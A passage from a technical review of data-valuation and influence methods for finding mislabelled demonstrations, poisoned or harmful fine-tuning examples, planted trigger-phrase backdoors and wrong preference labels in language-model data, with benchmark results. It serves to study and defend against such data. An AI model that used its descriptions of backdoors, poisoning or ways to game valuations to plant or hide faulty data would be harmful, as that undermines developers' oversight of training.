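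All of these scores take a lot of computation. Chang and Jia ran about 50,000 prompts for each combination of model and task, with 50 development questions per class. For a task with two classes, that is five million model answers. Their slowest case took more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, and they needed at least 10,000 prompts for good results. Nguyen and Wong aimed for each demonstration to appear about 30 times. With their pools of 400 demonstrations and, say, 20 per prompt, that takes only 600 prompts, or 120,000 answers to their 200 development questions.

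### Ten wrong labels in a hundred

To test detection, Xie and colleagues drew 100 demonstrations from a dataset of toxic and harmless texts, and another 100 from Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone has a high income. They changed ten labels in each pool and checked by hand that the new labels were really wrong. The table shows how many of the ten were among the lowest 10 and the lowest 20 values:

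| Score | Toxic text, ChatGPT-3.5 | Adult, ChatGPT-3.5 | Toxic text, GPT-J | Adult, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemoShapley | 3 and 7 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 7 | 4 and 6 |
| Beta-DemoShapley | 4 and 6 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 6 | 2 and 5 |
| Conditional accuracy | 2 and 5 | 2 and 6 | 1 and 5 | 3 and 6 |
| Prompt influence | 2 and 5 | 2 and 6 | 1 and 5 | 3 and 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 and 6 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
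| Guessing (expected) | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

Finding seven errors among the 20 lowest scores is clearly better than guessing, which would do as well only about once in 2,500 tries. Finding three among the lowest 10 is less impressive, because guessing would do as well about 6% of the time. Seven of those ten flags were wrong, which gives an F1 of 0.3. With the same cutoff and the same share of flipped labels, the ordinary Shapley value averaged an F1 of 0.44 in Wang and Jia's tests on their smaller datasets.

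The differences between the scores are too small to rank them. In a test with ten errors, a detector that catches each error with a probability of 60% would find five or fewer 37% of the time and seven or more 38% of the time. DemoShapley's lead of seven to five on toxic text could therefore easily be luck, and so could the competing scores' lead of six to five on Adult with ChatGPT-3.5. Over all four columns, DemoShapley put 25 of 40 errors among the lowest 20, compared with 22 each for Beta-DemoShapley, conditional accuracy and influence, and 16 for leave-one-out. Only leave-one-out looks worse than the rest, as it did on training data.

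Xie and colleagues suggest that Adult is harder because a flipped label there doesn't contradict what the model has learned about words. A label that calls an insult harmless is plainly wrong, but one that gives a well-educated 50-year-old a low income is only unusual. This explanation is plausible, and it would limit the method to tasks with clear-cut answers. But with GPT-J, DemoShapley did about as well on Adult as on toxic text, so the evidence for a difference is weak.

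They also report the average rank of the ten errors, where 1 is the lowest value and random guessing would give 50.5. For conditional accuracy with GPT-J on toxic text, the average was 47.2, even though five of the errors were among the lowest 20. The other five must have had an average rank of about 80, so several mislabelled examples scored higher than most correctly labelled ones.

The average ranks were better with ChatGPT-3.5 than with GPT-J for every score on both datasets. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models respond more to wrong demonstrations. If so, errors should be easier to detect with a stronger model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

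The out-of-distribution test in the same paper measures how well good demonstrations carry over to a new task, rather than detection. Xie and colleagues valued demonstrations on one task and used those with the highest values in prompts for a related task. With 16 film-review demonstrations chosen by DemoShapley, GPT-J classified the sentiment of financial news with an accuracy of 0.652, compared with 0.532 for random demonstrations. On BoolQ Contrast, a modified set of yes-or-no questions, selection made almost no difference (0.568 compared with 0.562). A detection test would instead mix demonstrations from a different source into the pool and check whether they got low values.

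### Correct but harmful, wrong but helpful

Demonstrations with correct labels differ a lot in usefulness, which makes wrong ones harder to pick out. Nguyen and Wong used standard datasets and flipped no labels. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LLaMA-13B was 82.6% accurate with random demonstrations and 68.3% accurate with the lowest-influence ones. Nearly all of these low-scoring demonstrations were presumably correctly labelled. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) makes the similar point that a demonstration can be valid for the task and still mislead the model about a particular question.

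Wrongly labelled demonstrations can also score high. Chang and Jia paired each input in a pool with every possible label and selected the 20 pairs with the highest conditional accuracy for each task. On most tasks, the selected labels were correct far more often than guessing would give, which is good evidence that the score is sensitive to wrong labels. On BoolQ, however, half of the selected labels were wrong, as guessing would give with two classes. Correcting them lowered average accuracy by 1.9 percentage points with GPT-J and 0.4 with OPT-13B. These models were only 61% and 65% accurate on BoolQ with randomly chosen, correctly labelled demonstrations. A model that can barely do the task probably can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its accuracy is of little use for finding wrong labels.

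Scores also depend on the model that produced them. Chang and Jia compared conditional accuracy between pairs of models and found correlations from -0.03 to 0.76, with the highest between two sizes of the same model. Scores computed on a small model may therefore not rank the demonstrations the same way as scores from a larger one.

### Other ways to deal with wrong demonstrations

The method in *DETAIL* needs only one pass through the model to score a whole prompt. It starts from the theory that a language model learns from demonstrations by fitting a simple regression internally, and it fits such a regression explicitly. For each demonstration, the method takes the model's internal representation just before the label, $m_i$, and fits weights $\beta$ that predict the labels $y_i$ from these representations. The score is the demonstration's self-influence in this regression:

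$$S_i = n\, g_i^{\top} (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_i, \qquad g_i = m_i\,(m_i^{\top}\beta - y_i) + \lambda\beta$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $G$ is the sum of $m_i m_i^{\top}$ over all of them, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights from growing too large. As with self-influence on training data, a high score suggests an error.

The test used 100 prompts, each with 20 demonstrations, four of which had wrong labels. The total of 400 wrong labels is a much firmer basis than ten. Self-influence found the errors after far fewer checks than leave-one-out and took about a tenth of the time. Leave-one-out was close to random inspection. But the experiment replaced the labels with meaningless letters, so that the model could not use what it had learned about them in training. A wrong label was wrong only because it disagreed with the other demonstrations. The result might differ with ordinary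 labels such as "positive".

The influence scores from *DETAIL* transferred between models better than Chang and Jia's results suggest. *DETAIL* used scores computed on Vicuna-7b, a small open model, to choose which ten of 20 demonstrations to remove from prompts for GPT-3.5. Average accuracy across four tasks was 17.9 percentage points higher than with random removal. Scores from different models may agree more on wrong labels than on finer differences between correct demonstrations.

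Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, might signal wrong labels with less compute. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) says wrong labels should raise perplexity, so it treats them as a kind of distribution shift. Chang and Jia found no correlation between perplexity and conditional accuracy, but they measured the perplexity of the input alone, which can't reveal a wrong label.

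Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Valuation based on Shapley Values*, use Shapley values to choose fewer and better prompts, including sets of worked examples. For prompts that vote on an answer, they also train a small model to predict a new prompt's value from its embedding. This shortcut would probably work badly for detecting errors, because it gives similar texts similar values, and a demonstration with a wrong label can differ from the correct version by a single word.

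Repairing labels is an alternative to ranking them. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, assumed that somebody had checked a tenth of the data. They used that tenth to train a small language model that reads ten demonstrations at once and writes out corrected labels. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, GPT-Neo's accuracy was 78.4% with clean demonstrations and 51.5% with half the labels wrong. Repairing the labels raised it to 76.2%.

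Repair did not always make the labels more accurate, though. On film reviews with five grades from "terrible" to "great", it cut the share of correct labels from 90% to 67.3% when the noise rate was 10%. Even so, GPT-Neo did better with the repaired labels in one version of this test, at 36.8% against 33.6%. As with the BoolQ examples, the labels that helped the model most were not the correct ones, perhaps because the repair model made the grades more consistent with one another.

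Kang and colleagues also tried dropping demonstrations whose labels a classifier gave a low probability. On the sentence pairs, with similar examples retrieved for each question, this reduced GPT-Neo's accuracy from 70.3% to 44.6% even when every label was correct. They attribute the drop to an imperfect classifier, which may have removed far more examples of one class than of the other.

### Do current models still suffer?

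The scores can find mislabelled demonstrations, at least on some tasks. In *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction*, Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone (2026) tested three language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Gemma-4 31B) and two decision models, which choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. The five tasks were to predict properties of peptides, short chains of amino acids.

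In 22 of the 25 combinations of model and task, including all 15 with a language model, giving every demonstration a wrong label did more harm than removing the demonstrations. The class-averaged F1 score fell by an average of 0.432 with wrong labels and 0.223 with no demonstrations. The largest fall, 0.693, was for GPT-6.1 Sol. Strong models clearly use the labels in the prompt, but this experiment doesn't show how a few wrong labels would affect them.

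Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested more realistic amounts of noise. For each question, the system looked up the most similar labelled examples in a pool and put them in the prompt. Random label errors in 30% of the pool lowered the accuracy of a decision model called Jev by 3.9 percentage points. When the wrong labels were easily confused with the correct ones, accuracy fell by 7.0 points for Jev and by an average of 12.6 points for six other decision models. With 10% of the pool mislabelled this way, Jev's accuracy fell by only 1.8 points on the two datasets tested. Wrong labels in the pool also hurt a GPT-6 Luna chat model on the one dataset tried.

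One of Bodner's experiments helps explain why such errors are hard to detect. Given three correct demonstrations, Jev answered about 92% of the questions correctly. Making one label wrong lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, making two wrong lowered it by 11.4, and making all three wrong lowered it by 38.2. As with the nine correct cats earlier, correct labels hide the effect of a wrong one. A detector therefore needs to try prompts that contain a wrong label and few correct ones, as DemoShapley does by starting from an empty prompt.

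Checking a random tenth of the noisy pool recovered 0.7 points, and checking the tenth that the system retrieved most often recovered 1.0. With 30% of labels wrong, a random tenth contains on average only a tenth of the errors, while a perfect detector could select a tenth made up entirely of mislabelled examples and so remove a third of the errors. Bodner tried one simple detector, which dropped pool examples whose labels differed from Jev's answers when it was given no demonstrations, but it didn't help.

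KNN-Shapley might do better here, because it too matches each labelled example with similar inputs. It needs no calls to the language model, so it could score a pool of many thousands of examples. How well it works would depend on whether the language model treats the retrieved labels roughly as votes, and Bodner's results suggest this is only partly true. A formula that simply added up the evidence for each label predicted only half of the extra harm from wrong labels that all pointed to the same answer.

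## Can the scores find faulty examples in a language model's training data?

The scores can find faulty examples if the person searching already has examples of the fault. Researchers have planted harmful, poisoned or wrong examples in fine-tuning data, then looked for the training examples that push a model towards the same behaviour. The best scores found most of the planted examples. However, a score that finds one kind of fault can miss another completely, and a plain similarity measure or a safety classifier sometimes does better than the scores. The scores also help find wrong preference labels, but more than half of their flags on real data were false alarms.

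### What replaces retraining

Estimating Shapley values by retraining can take one training run per example for every random order of the examples. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) estimate that this would take at least 2,600 GPU-hours for 160,800 examples and a model with nine billion parameters. But 2,600 GPU-hours wouldn't cover even one complete order, because each run would get less than a GPU-minute. Valuing pretraining data is even less feasible. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) note that computing every example's gradient once takes about as much work as one pass of training, which often costs over a million dollars.

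Most of the alternatives start from the influence formula, which multiplies a training example's gradient by that of a reference example, with the inverse Hessian in between. For a model with eight billion parameters, one gradient takes up 16 GB, so nobody can store one for every example. Researchers therefore use a matrix $P$ to compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers:

$$I(z, z') = (P g_{z'})^{\top} (P H P^{\top})^{-1} (P g_z)$$

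Here $g_z$ is the gradient of the training example and $g_{z'}$ that of the reference example. The problem is now the size of the matrix, which would be 128 TB for this model. A layer's gradient is a sum over the tokens of the text, and each term is the product of two much shorter vectors, the layer's input and the loss gradient at its output. LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, compresses these two vectors before multiplying them, which needs matrices of only about 1 GB. On a billion tokens of web text, LoGra compared 79,000 pairs of training and reference examples per second, against 12 for the best uncompressed method. It was slightly less accurate in retraining tests on small models.

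LESS, another compressed-gradient score, works on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. It compares the compressed gradients by their cosine, which depends only on their direction.

Representation-based scores use the model's internal activations instead of its parameters. The simplest, representation similarity, is the cosine between the activations for a training example and those for a reference example. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents RepT, which joins two vectors for each example and takes the cosine between the joined vectors of two examples. One is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The other is the loss gradient with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, which shows how that activation would have to change to produce the response.

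Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, kept the Shapley value but changed what it measures. They treat each training step as a separate game, in which the players are the examples in that step's batch and the utility is the fall in validation loss. For a small step, the fall is approximately a sum with one term per example. When contributions simply add up, an example's Shapley value is its own term, so there is no need to sample subsets. Adding the terms over the whole run gives

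$$\phi_i \approx \sum_{t:\, i \in B_t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)^{\top} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $\eta_t$ the step size and $\theta_t$ the parameters. The most efficient version adds almost nothing to the training time. Its values belong to one particular model, while ordinary Shapley values describe the learning algorithm in general. They also don't measure what an example adds to a very small training set, where the ordinary Shapley value gets most of its signal about wrong labels. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) adds a practical limit: the validation data has to be ready before training starts. Someone who discovers a new fault afterwards would have to train again. None of the tests below includes this method.

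### Why short responses can top the ranking

The dot product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as on how closely their directions match. Suppose the reference example's gradient has length 1. A three-word response whose gradient has length 20 and a cosine of 0.1 with the reference gradient scores 2.0, while a long response whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. The short response therefore ranks first, even though it is nearly irrelevant to the reference example.

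Short responses tend to have large gradients. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, a response's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, which partly cancel in a long response. Choe and colleagues found that plain influence functions often ranked outliers with large gradients as the most valuable data. They corrected for this by scaling each score by the training example's self-influence.

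Using the cosine also removes the effect of length, but it doesn't always help. The RepT experiments compared TracIn, which takes the dot product of gradients, with a version that normalises them first. With Llama-3-8B, normalising raised precision among the top 100 from 0.19 to 0.42 in a search for harmful examples. In a search for false statements about silver, it lowered precision from 0.42 to 0.24. Perhaps the planted statements were shorter than the other responses, so TracIn's bias towards short responses helped to find them.

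### Planted faults and simple rivals

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chat examples and fine-tuned three models. Each score ranked the training examples by their link to other unsafe examples from the same sources. In a harder version, the ordinary data included safe look-alikes, such as refusals of toxic requests. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for Llama-3.1-8B, along with those for two safety classifiers that classify each example from its text. Random ranking would score about 0.01 or less.

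| Score | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Representation similarity, which Jiao and colleagues included as a simple baseline, beat every gradient score here. The gradient scores came closer on the two smaller models, and LESS was slightly ahead on one of them. All of these scores did worse with the look-alikes present, because a refusal of a toxic request resembles a toxic answer to it. The look-alikes barely affected the classifiers, even though only the other scores had the advantage of using unsafe examples from the same sources. For this fault, an AI judge is the better tool whenever the data may contain refusals. Some judges do poorly, though,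 and OpenAI's moderation tool scored only 0.27 and 0.25.

The same benchmark also has a test with false facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training data, such as Microsoft with Google, and looked for the training examples behind the model's false answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity and gradient cosine each ranked 63% of the relevant examples in the top 50, compared with 31% for keyword matching. They designed the replacements to make keyword matching harder, because it often beat the gradient methods in earlier benchmarks without them.

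RepT's results look much better. The table gives precision among the 100 highest-ranked examples for Llama-3-8B:

| Planted fault | Share of data | RepT | LESS | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 250 of 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Backdoor, with a trigger word in the prompt | 250 of 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Silver's symbol given as Na | 100 of 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
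| Canada replaced by Korea | 100 of 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

LESS and TracIn did no better than guessing on the backdoor, but RepT was compared only with six gradient methods, not with text search or an AI judge. All the false statements in the third row concern silver and the clean data is general instructions, so a search for "silver" might have done nearly as well. The harmful answers also weren't mixed with similar-looking safe ones, and in *DATE-LM* plain representation similarity was almost perfect under that condition. RepT's gradient half does help, because precision fell when either half was removed, but whether it helps enough to tell a refusal from a harmful answer is still untested.

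A search based on one bad response tends to return training examples with similar wording, even if the user is interested in a general trait such as malice. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead represents the trait as a direction $v$ in the model's activations and estimates how each training example changes the activation along $v$. A simpler version, the vector filter, takes the dot product of $v$ with an example's own activation. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, about 20 times faster than the full method.

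They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half faulty: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong maths solutions. They mostly judged the rankings by removing examples, retraining and having an AI model rate the retrained model for malice or flattery. For malice in Qwen, the full method worked best on all four datasets. The vector filter was often competitive but sometimes failed entirely on the maths errors, which look nothing like malice. These results don't show what share of the flagged examples were faulty. Kowal and colleagues measured detection in a very small story-writing model with a backdoor, where the AUPRC was 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing, since half the data was poisoned.

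### Different scores answer different questions

When two methods rank the same training data differently, people usually blame approximation error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, a later paper from the group behind RepT, argue that the methods are often estimating different things. An influence score answers a "what if" question, and the question is incomplete without three choices:

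- the behaviour $B$ to explain, such as the loss on a response or the model's score for one answer
- the change to the training example, such as removing it or giving it slightly more weight
- the process that turns this change into a new model, such as full retraining or a single gradient step

The influence of example $k$ on the behaviour for a query $q$ is then

$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k) - B(q;\theta)\right]$$

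where $\theta$ is the actual model, $\theta_k$ is the one that would result from the change, and the average is over any randomness in training. Two methods that differ in any of the three choices can rank the data differently even if both compute their quantity exactly. Comparing a method with leave-one-out retraining is therefore a fair test of its accuracy only if it was meant to estimate leave-one-out.

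To separate disagreement caused by approximation error from disagreement caused by the choice of which effect to measure, Li and colleagues used a logistic regression on pictures of clothes, for which they could compute the effects very precisely. They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Replacing the loss on the query with the logit (raw score) of its class gave a $\tau$ of 0.41. Replacing a single gradient step with full re-optimisation, as the inverse Hessian represents it, gave 0.04. Changing the effect being measured could therefore make the rankings nearly unrelated by itself, though there was also approximation error, which grew with the size of the change.

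The formula does not have to use an average. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note that removing an example changes the whole distribution of possible outcomes, because training is random. In their small regression task, removing one example changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much less certain, so a score based on averages would miss most of the effect.

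Loss on the query is the usual choice of behaviour, and Li and colleagues show that it can hide faulty examples. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of them with random wrong labels, and used 5,000 images with checked labels as queries. The table shows AUROC, followed by the precision among the 10% of images ranked most harmful:

| Method | Loss | Logit of the correct class | Margin over the next class |
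|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 0.65, 0.51 | 0.60, 0.39 | 0.64, 0.51 |
| TracIn | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.72, 0.83 | 0.60, 0.70 |
| Inverse Hessian | 0.76, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.49 | 0.74, 0.78 |

TracIn's AUROC was at chance level when it used the loss, but when it used the logit, five in six of the examples it flagged were faulty. One likely reason is that the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes once the model is confident about a query, while that of the logit doesn't. The logit doesn't help every method, since the inverse-Hessian method did worse with it than with the loss. Representation similarity, which ignores the labels, scored 0.53.

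These results are unimpressive for randomly flipped labels. TracIn's precision of 0.83 among the top 10% means it found about 42% of the wrong labels. In the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, the averaged margin found 93% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 at the same error rate by flagging 20% of the images, and it needed no checked labels.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions, each with an explanation followed by an answer letter. They changed the answer to a wrong one in 500 examples and replaced the explanation with one from a different question in another 500. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.10 for each type of fault.

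When the behaviour was the model's score for the answer letter, or that letter's lead over the next best, the four gradient methods found the wrong answers with an AUPRC between 0.64 and 0.94. When it was the loss on the explanation, they scored 0.11 to 0.13, close to guessing. The pattern reversed for swapped explanations, where a one-step gradient method scored 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24 with the answer letter's lead. Loss over the whole response, the default, was better at finding swapped explanations than wrong answers, because the answer is one letter among many words and contributes little to the average. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same reversal.

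Representation similarity had an AUPRC of 0.10 on both faults, the same as guessing, even though it had performed best in *DATE-LM*. The unsafe examples there differed from the rest in topic and style, whereas a corrupted example here looks like any other science question, so similarity can't tell them apart. Li and colleagues added two signals, one for how training on the example would change the model's output and one for the behaviour of interest. Using both raised the AUPRC to 0.98 for wrong answers and 0.51 for swapped explanations, but neither was enough alone. The study didn't test an AI judge, which would probably do well because the faults can be obvious from reading the example, as when an explanation of which word is the odd one out says that water is wet.

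A third experiment shows that these scores can trace a backdoor someone has already seen in action but are poor at revealing an unknown one. The 5,000 training examples included 500 that taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context, and 500 harmless ones with the same phrase in another context. On queries that contained the trigger, with the wrong answer as the target, TracIn reached an AUPRC of 0.87 using the answer's logit, against 0.48 using the response loss. On queries without the trigger, no gradient method scored above 0.31 for any measure of the model's behaviour.

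The paper implies that the behaviour should suit both the fault and the method. This choice is easy when the fault is a wrong answer letter. For the image labels, Li and colleagues could identify the best choice only because they knew which labels they had changed. Someone with real data could plant a few errors and see which choice finds them, but this assumes that the real errors behave like the planted ones.

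### Wrong preference labels

Developers train models to behave well partly on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two responses, and a label for which response a person or an AI judge preferred. A wrong label teaches the model to favour the worse response. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels on 6.1% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, which an AI model had labelled, and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, which people and AI had labelled together. The flagged labels are only suspected errors. Disagreement over labels is greatest on complex or ambiguous prompts, so the chance of a wrong label depends on the input.

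*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of data-cleaning methods, sorts the usual ones into AI judges, scores from a reward model (a model trained to predict which response people prefer) and simple heuristics. None of these estimates what a pair contributes to training.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tried influence functions instead. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response or, in a second test, 4.17% to favour the more flattering one. They then trained a Llama-3-8B reward model and estimated each pair's effect on its validation loss. In both tests, influence functions detected the flips better than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors. However, current models would be stronger judges than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The validation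 sets were also matched to the faults. In the length test, for example, every preferred validation response was helpful and short. When people checked 100 flagged pairs from the original, unaltered data, they judged 47 to be mislabelled.

A preference pair can harm a model even if its label is correct. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a pair that helps one model may harm another, and that ordinary influence functions give some pairs exaggerated scores. A wrong label is wrong whichever model trains on it, so a score that changes sign between models must also measure something else.

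Song and colleagues avoid gradients by placing training examples in a prompt. For each example, they retrieve the 15 others with the most similar prompts. They show the model one of these neighbours as a demonstration and measure how much it changes the log-probability of the recorded response. This change is the neighbour's marginal contribution to an empty prompt, the first term of its Shapley value. It had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with Shapley values estimated from longer prompts, and took a nineteenth of the compute. Scoring all 160,800 pairs of Anthropic's data took under ten GPU-hours.

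The method was also tested on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate single responses from 0 to 4. It flagged those of the 8,433 top-rated responses that made the model worse at predicting similar top-rated responses. Each flagged response was then matched with a similar low-rated one, which gave 70 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that 18 of the 70 pairs (26%) had contradictory ratings, compared with 4 of 70 pairs (6%) from the unflagged data. On Anthropic's preference data, flagged pairs contained 2.2 times as many confirmed errors as random pairs.

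The filter saves work but misses most of the errors. Without it, the matching step would have produced 2,610 pairs. If 6% of the unflagged pairs are contradictory, the filter missed about 145 errors and caught roughly one in nine. That estimate rests on only four errors, but running the AI judge on all 2,610 pairs would have been affordable and would probably have found many more.

Song and colleagues report that KNN-Shapley failed on the same data, based on the lack of correlation between its values and the Shapley values from prompts ($\rho = 0.0003$). This shows that the two scores measure different things, but not that KNN-Shapley is worse at finding wrong ratings, since the researchers didn't send its lowest-valued responses to the judge.

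## How much do the flags depend on the user's choices?

A data value depends on the example, the learning algorithm, the method of scoring models and the validation set. If the user changes any of the last three, the values change, and the flags may change too. In one set of tests, small changes to the scoring could move 2% to 5% of examples into or out of the lowest 10% of values. Switching from accuracy to another common metric can reorder a whole dataset. Errors in the validation set also distort the values, and contributors who are paid according to the values have a reason to manipulate them.

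### Choices that leave the final model unchanged

To build a model, a user only has to decide how the algorithm handles the full dataset. Computing a Shapley value also requires the utility of many smaller subsets, on which nobody would normally train a model, so the user has to decide how to handle those too. Diehl and Wilson (2025) examine three such choices in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*.

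One choice the user makes is how to score very small subsets. With 100 input variables, ordinary linear regression has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records. The user could switch to a form of regression that works on small samples, or give every such subset the utility of an untrained model. Both are reasonable, and neither affects the model trained on all the records. The OpenDataVal software ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the dataset.

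This choice matters for detection because wrong labels do most of their harm in small subsets. In the three-example case at the start, the mislabelled example C had a Shapley value of -0.1. If the user instead gives every single-example subset the untrained score of 0.5, C adds 0 to the empty set, 0.1 to A or B alone (utility rises from 0.5 to 0.6) and 0 to A and B together. Its value becomes about +0.03. C still ranks below A and B, which get 0.18 each, but a rule that flags negative values would miss it. The choice has the most effect on scores that give more weight to small subsets. With 200 training examples, subsets of fewer than five get 2.5% of the weight in the ordinary Shapley value and 32% in Beta(16,1).

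The user also has to choose a scale for the score. Mean squared error and its square root always agree on which of two models is better, so they lead to the same final model. They can still rank the training examples differently. Take three examples, X, Y and Z, with these invented errors:

| Training subset | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| X | 81 | 9 |
| Y | 100 | 10 |
| X, Z | 25 | 5 |
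| Y, Z | 9 | 3 |

With three examples, the Shapley value of X minus that of Y is the average of two gaps: X alone minus Y alone, and X with Z minus Y with Z. For squared error the gaps are 19 and -16, so X is ahead by 1.5. For the square root they are 1 and -2, so Y is ahead by 0.5.

The third choice is how to weigh different kinds of error. Diehl and Wilson use a score called net benefit,

$$\mathrm{NB} = T - \frac{p}{1-p}\,F$$

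where $T$ is the rate of true positives, $F$ is the rate of false positives, and $p$ sets the cost of a false alarm. At $p = 0.5$, a false positive cancels out one true positive. At $p = 0.6$, it cancels out one and a half. People rarely know these costs exactly, and the trained classifier is the same either way.

Diehl and Wilson varied one choice at a time on three classification and two regression datasets. They tried different cutoffs for "too small", up to 10% of the dataset, compared squared error with its square root, and set $p$ to values between 0.5 and 0.6. Payments based on the values changed a lot. On a credit dataset, changing the cutoff could change the median person's payment by about five times the average payment.

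The flags were more stable. If a filter deletes the 100 lowest-valued of 1,000 examples, 20 to 50 examples would be deleted under some settings and kept under others. When only two settings are compared, as many examples enter the bottom 100 as leave it, so 10 to 25 of the 100 deletions would differ. Diehl and Wilson didn't check how many of these examples were mislabelled. Examples near the cutoff are the most likely to move, so a mislabelled example with a clearly negative value would probably stay in the bottom 100.

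### Switching to another metric or model

Larger changes can alter the ranking much more. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, valued 100 training examples from each of eight datasets, using accuracy, F1 and log-loss in turn as the utility. They used the same random orders for every metric, so sampling differences can't explain the results. F1 here measures the classifier, not a detector of bad examples. Log-loss penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. The table gives the average Kendall correlation between two rankings, with the range over the datasets in brackets. A negative correlation means the two metrics tend to rank examples in opposite orders.

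| Score | Accuracy and F1 | Accuracy and log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.42 (-0.47 to 0.95) | 0.03 (-0.59 to 0.67) |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.46 (-0.44 to 0.95) | 0.05 (-0.66 to 0.74) |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.84 (0.40 to 0.99) | 0.04 (-0.53 to 0.38) |

Data Banzhaf was much more stable than the other methods when the metric changed from accuracy to F1, but it had no advantage when the metric changed to log-loss. Changing the model had a smaller effect. On four datasets, Shapley rankings from a logistic regression and a small neural network had Spearman correlations of 0.62 to 0.82.

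These datasets had no planted errors, so the correlations don't show how much worse detection would be. Two metrics could rank every correctly labelled example differently and still both rank the mislabelled ones last. For influence scores, though, Li and colleagues' tests showed that the choice clearly affects detection.

### Searching for a convenient utility

Someone who wants certain data to look valuable can exploit the freedom to choose the utility. The simplest way is to compute the values under several defensible utilities and report the one that favours that data. An outsider would find this hard to detect because the reported utility is reasonable in itself.

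Diehl and Wilson show that the search needs little extra computing. To find the best cutoff for small subsets, the valuator stores the average utilities for each subset size and recombines them for every possible cutoff, without training more models. For net benefit, a group's total value changes linearly with $p/(1-p)$, so the best $p$ is always at one end of the allowed range and the valuator needs to check only the two ends.

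Their proofs cover a group's total value, not its chance of passing a filter. But anyone can try a short list of utilities to find one that keeps a favoured group out of the bottom 10%. An honest user can run the same search to find out how much the result depends on the choice of utility.

### Noise in the validation inputs

Changing the validation set can change the values even if the metric, the model and the training data stay the same. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the inputs of validation examples, but not to their labels, and recomputed soft-label KNN-Shapley values. On a synthetic dataset with two classes and on real credit-card data, more noise lowered the average value, pushed the values closer to zero and reduced the number of training examples with positive values.

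The sum rule explains the lower average. If noise reduces the utility of the full training set from 0.9 to 0.7 in a two-class problem, where guessing gives a utility of 0.5, the average value falls from $0.4/N$ to $0.2/N$.

Shen and colleagues trace the other changes to a reshuffling of neighbours. Moving a validation example changes which training examples are closest to it, so the credit and blame go to different ones. The effect depends on where the validation example lies:

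- Near the boundary between classes, the neighbours have mixed labels. A small move can swap helpful neighbours with harmful ones, so positive and negative contributions cancel and the values shrink towards zero.
- Far from the boundary, nearly all the close neighbours have the same label. Noise doesn't change the prediction and hardly narrows the range of values, but it spreads the credit differently, and fewer training examples end up with a positive total.

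In tests with two validation examples, the number of positive values fell by about 700 when both examples were far from the boundary, and by about 500 or 300 when at least one was near it. Tests with one or two validation examples give only weak grounds for separating the two roles, although the pattern held at several noise levels.

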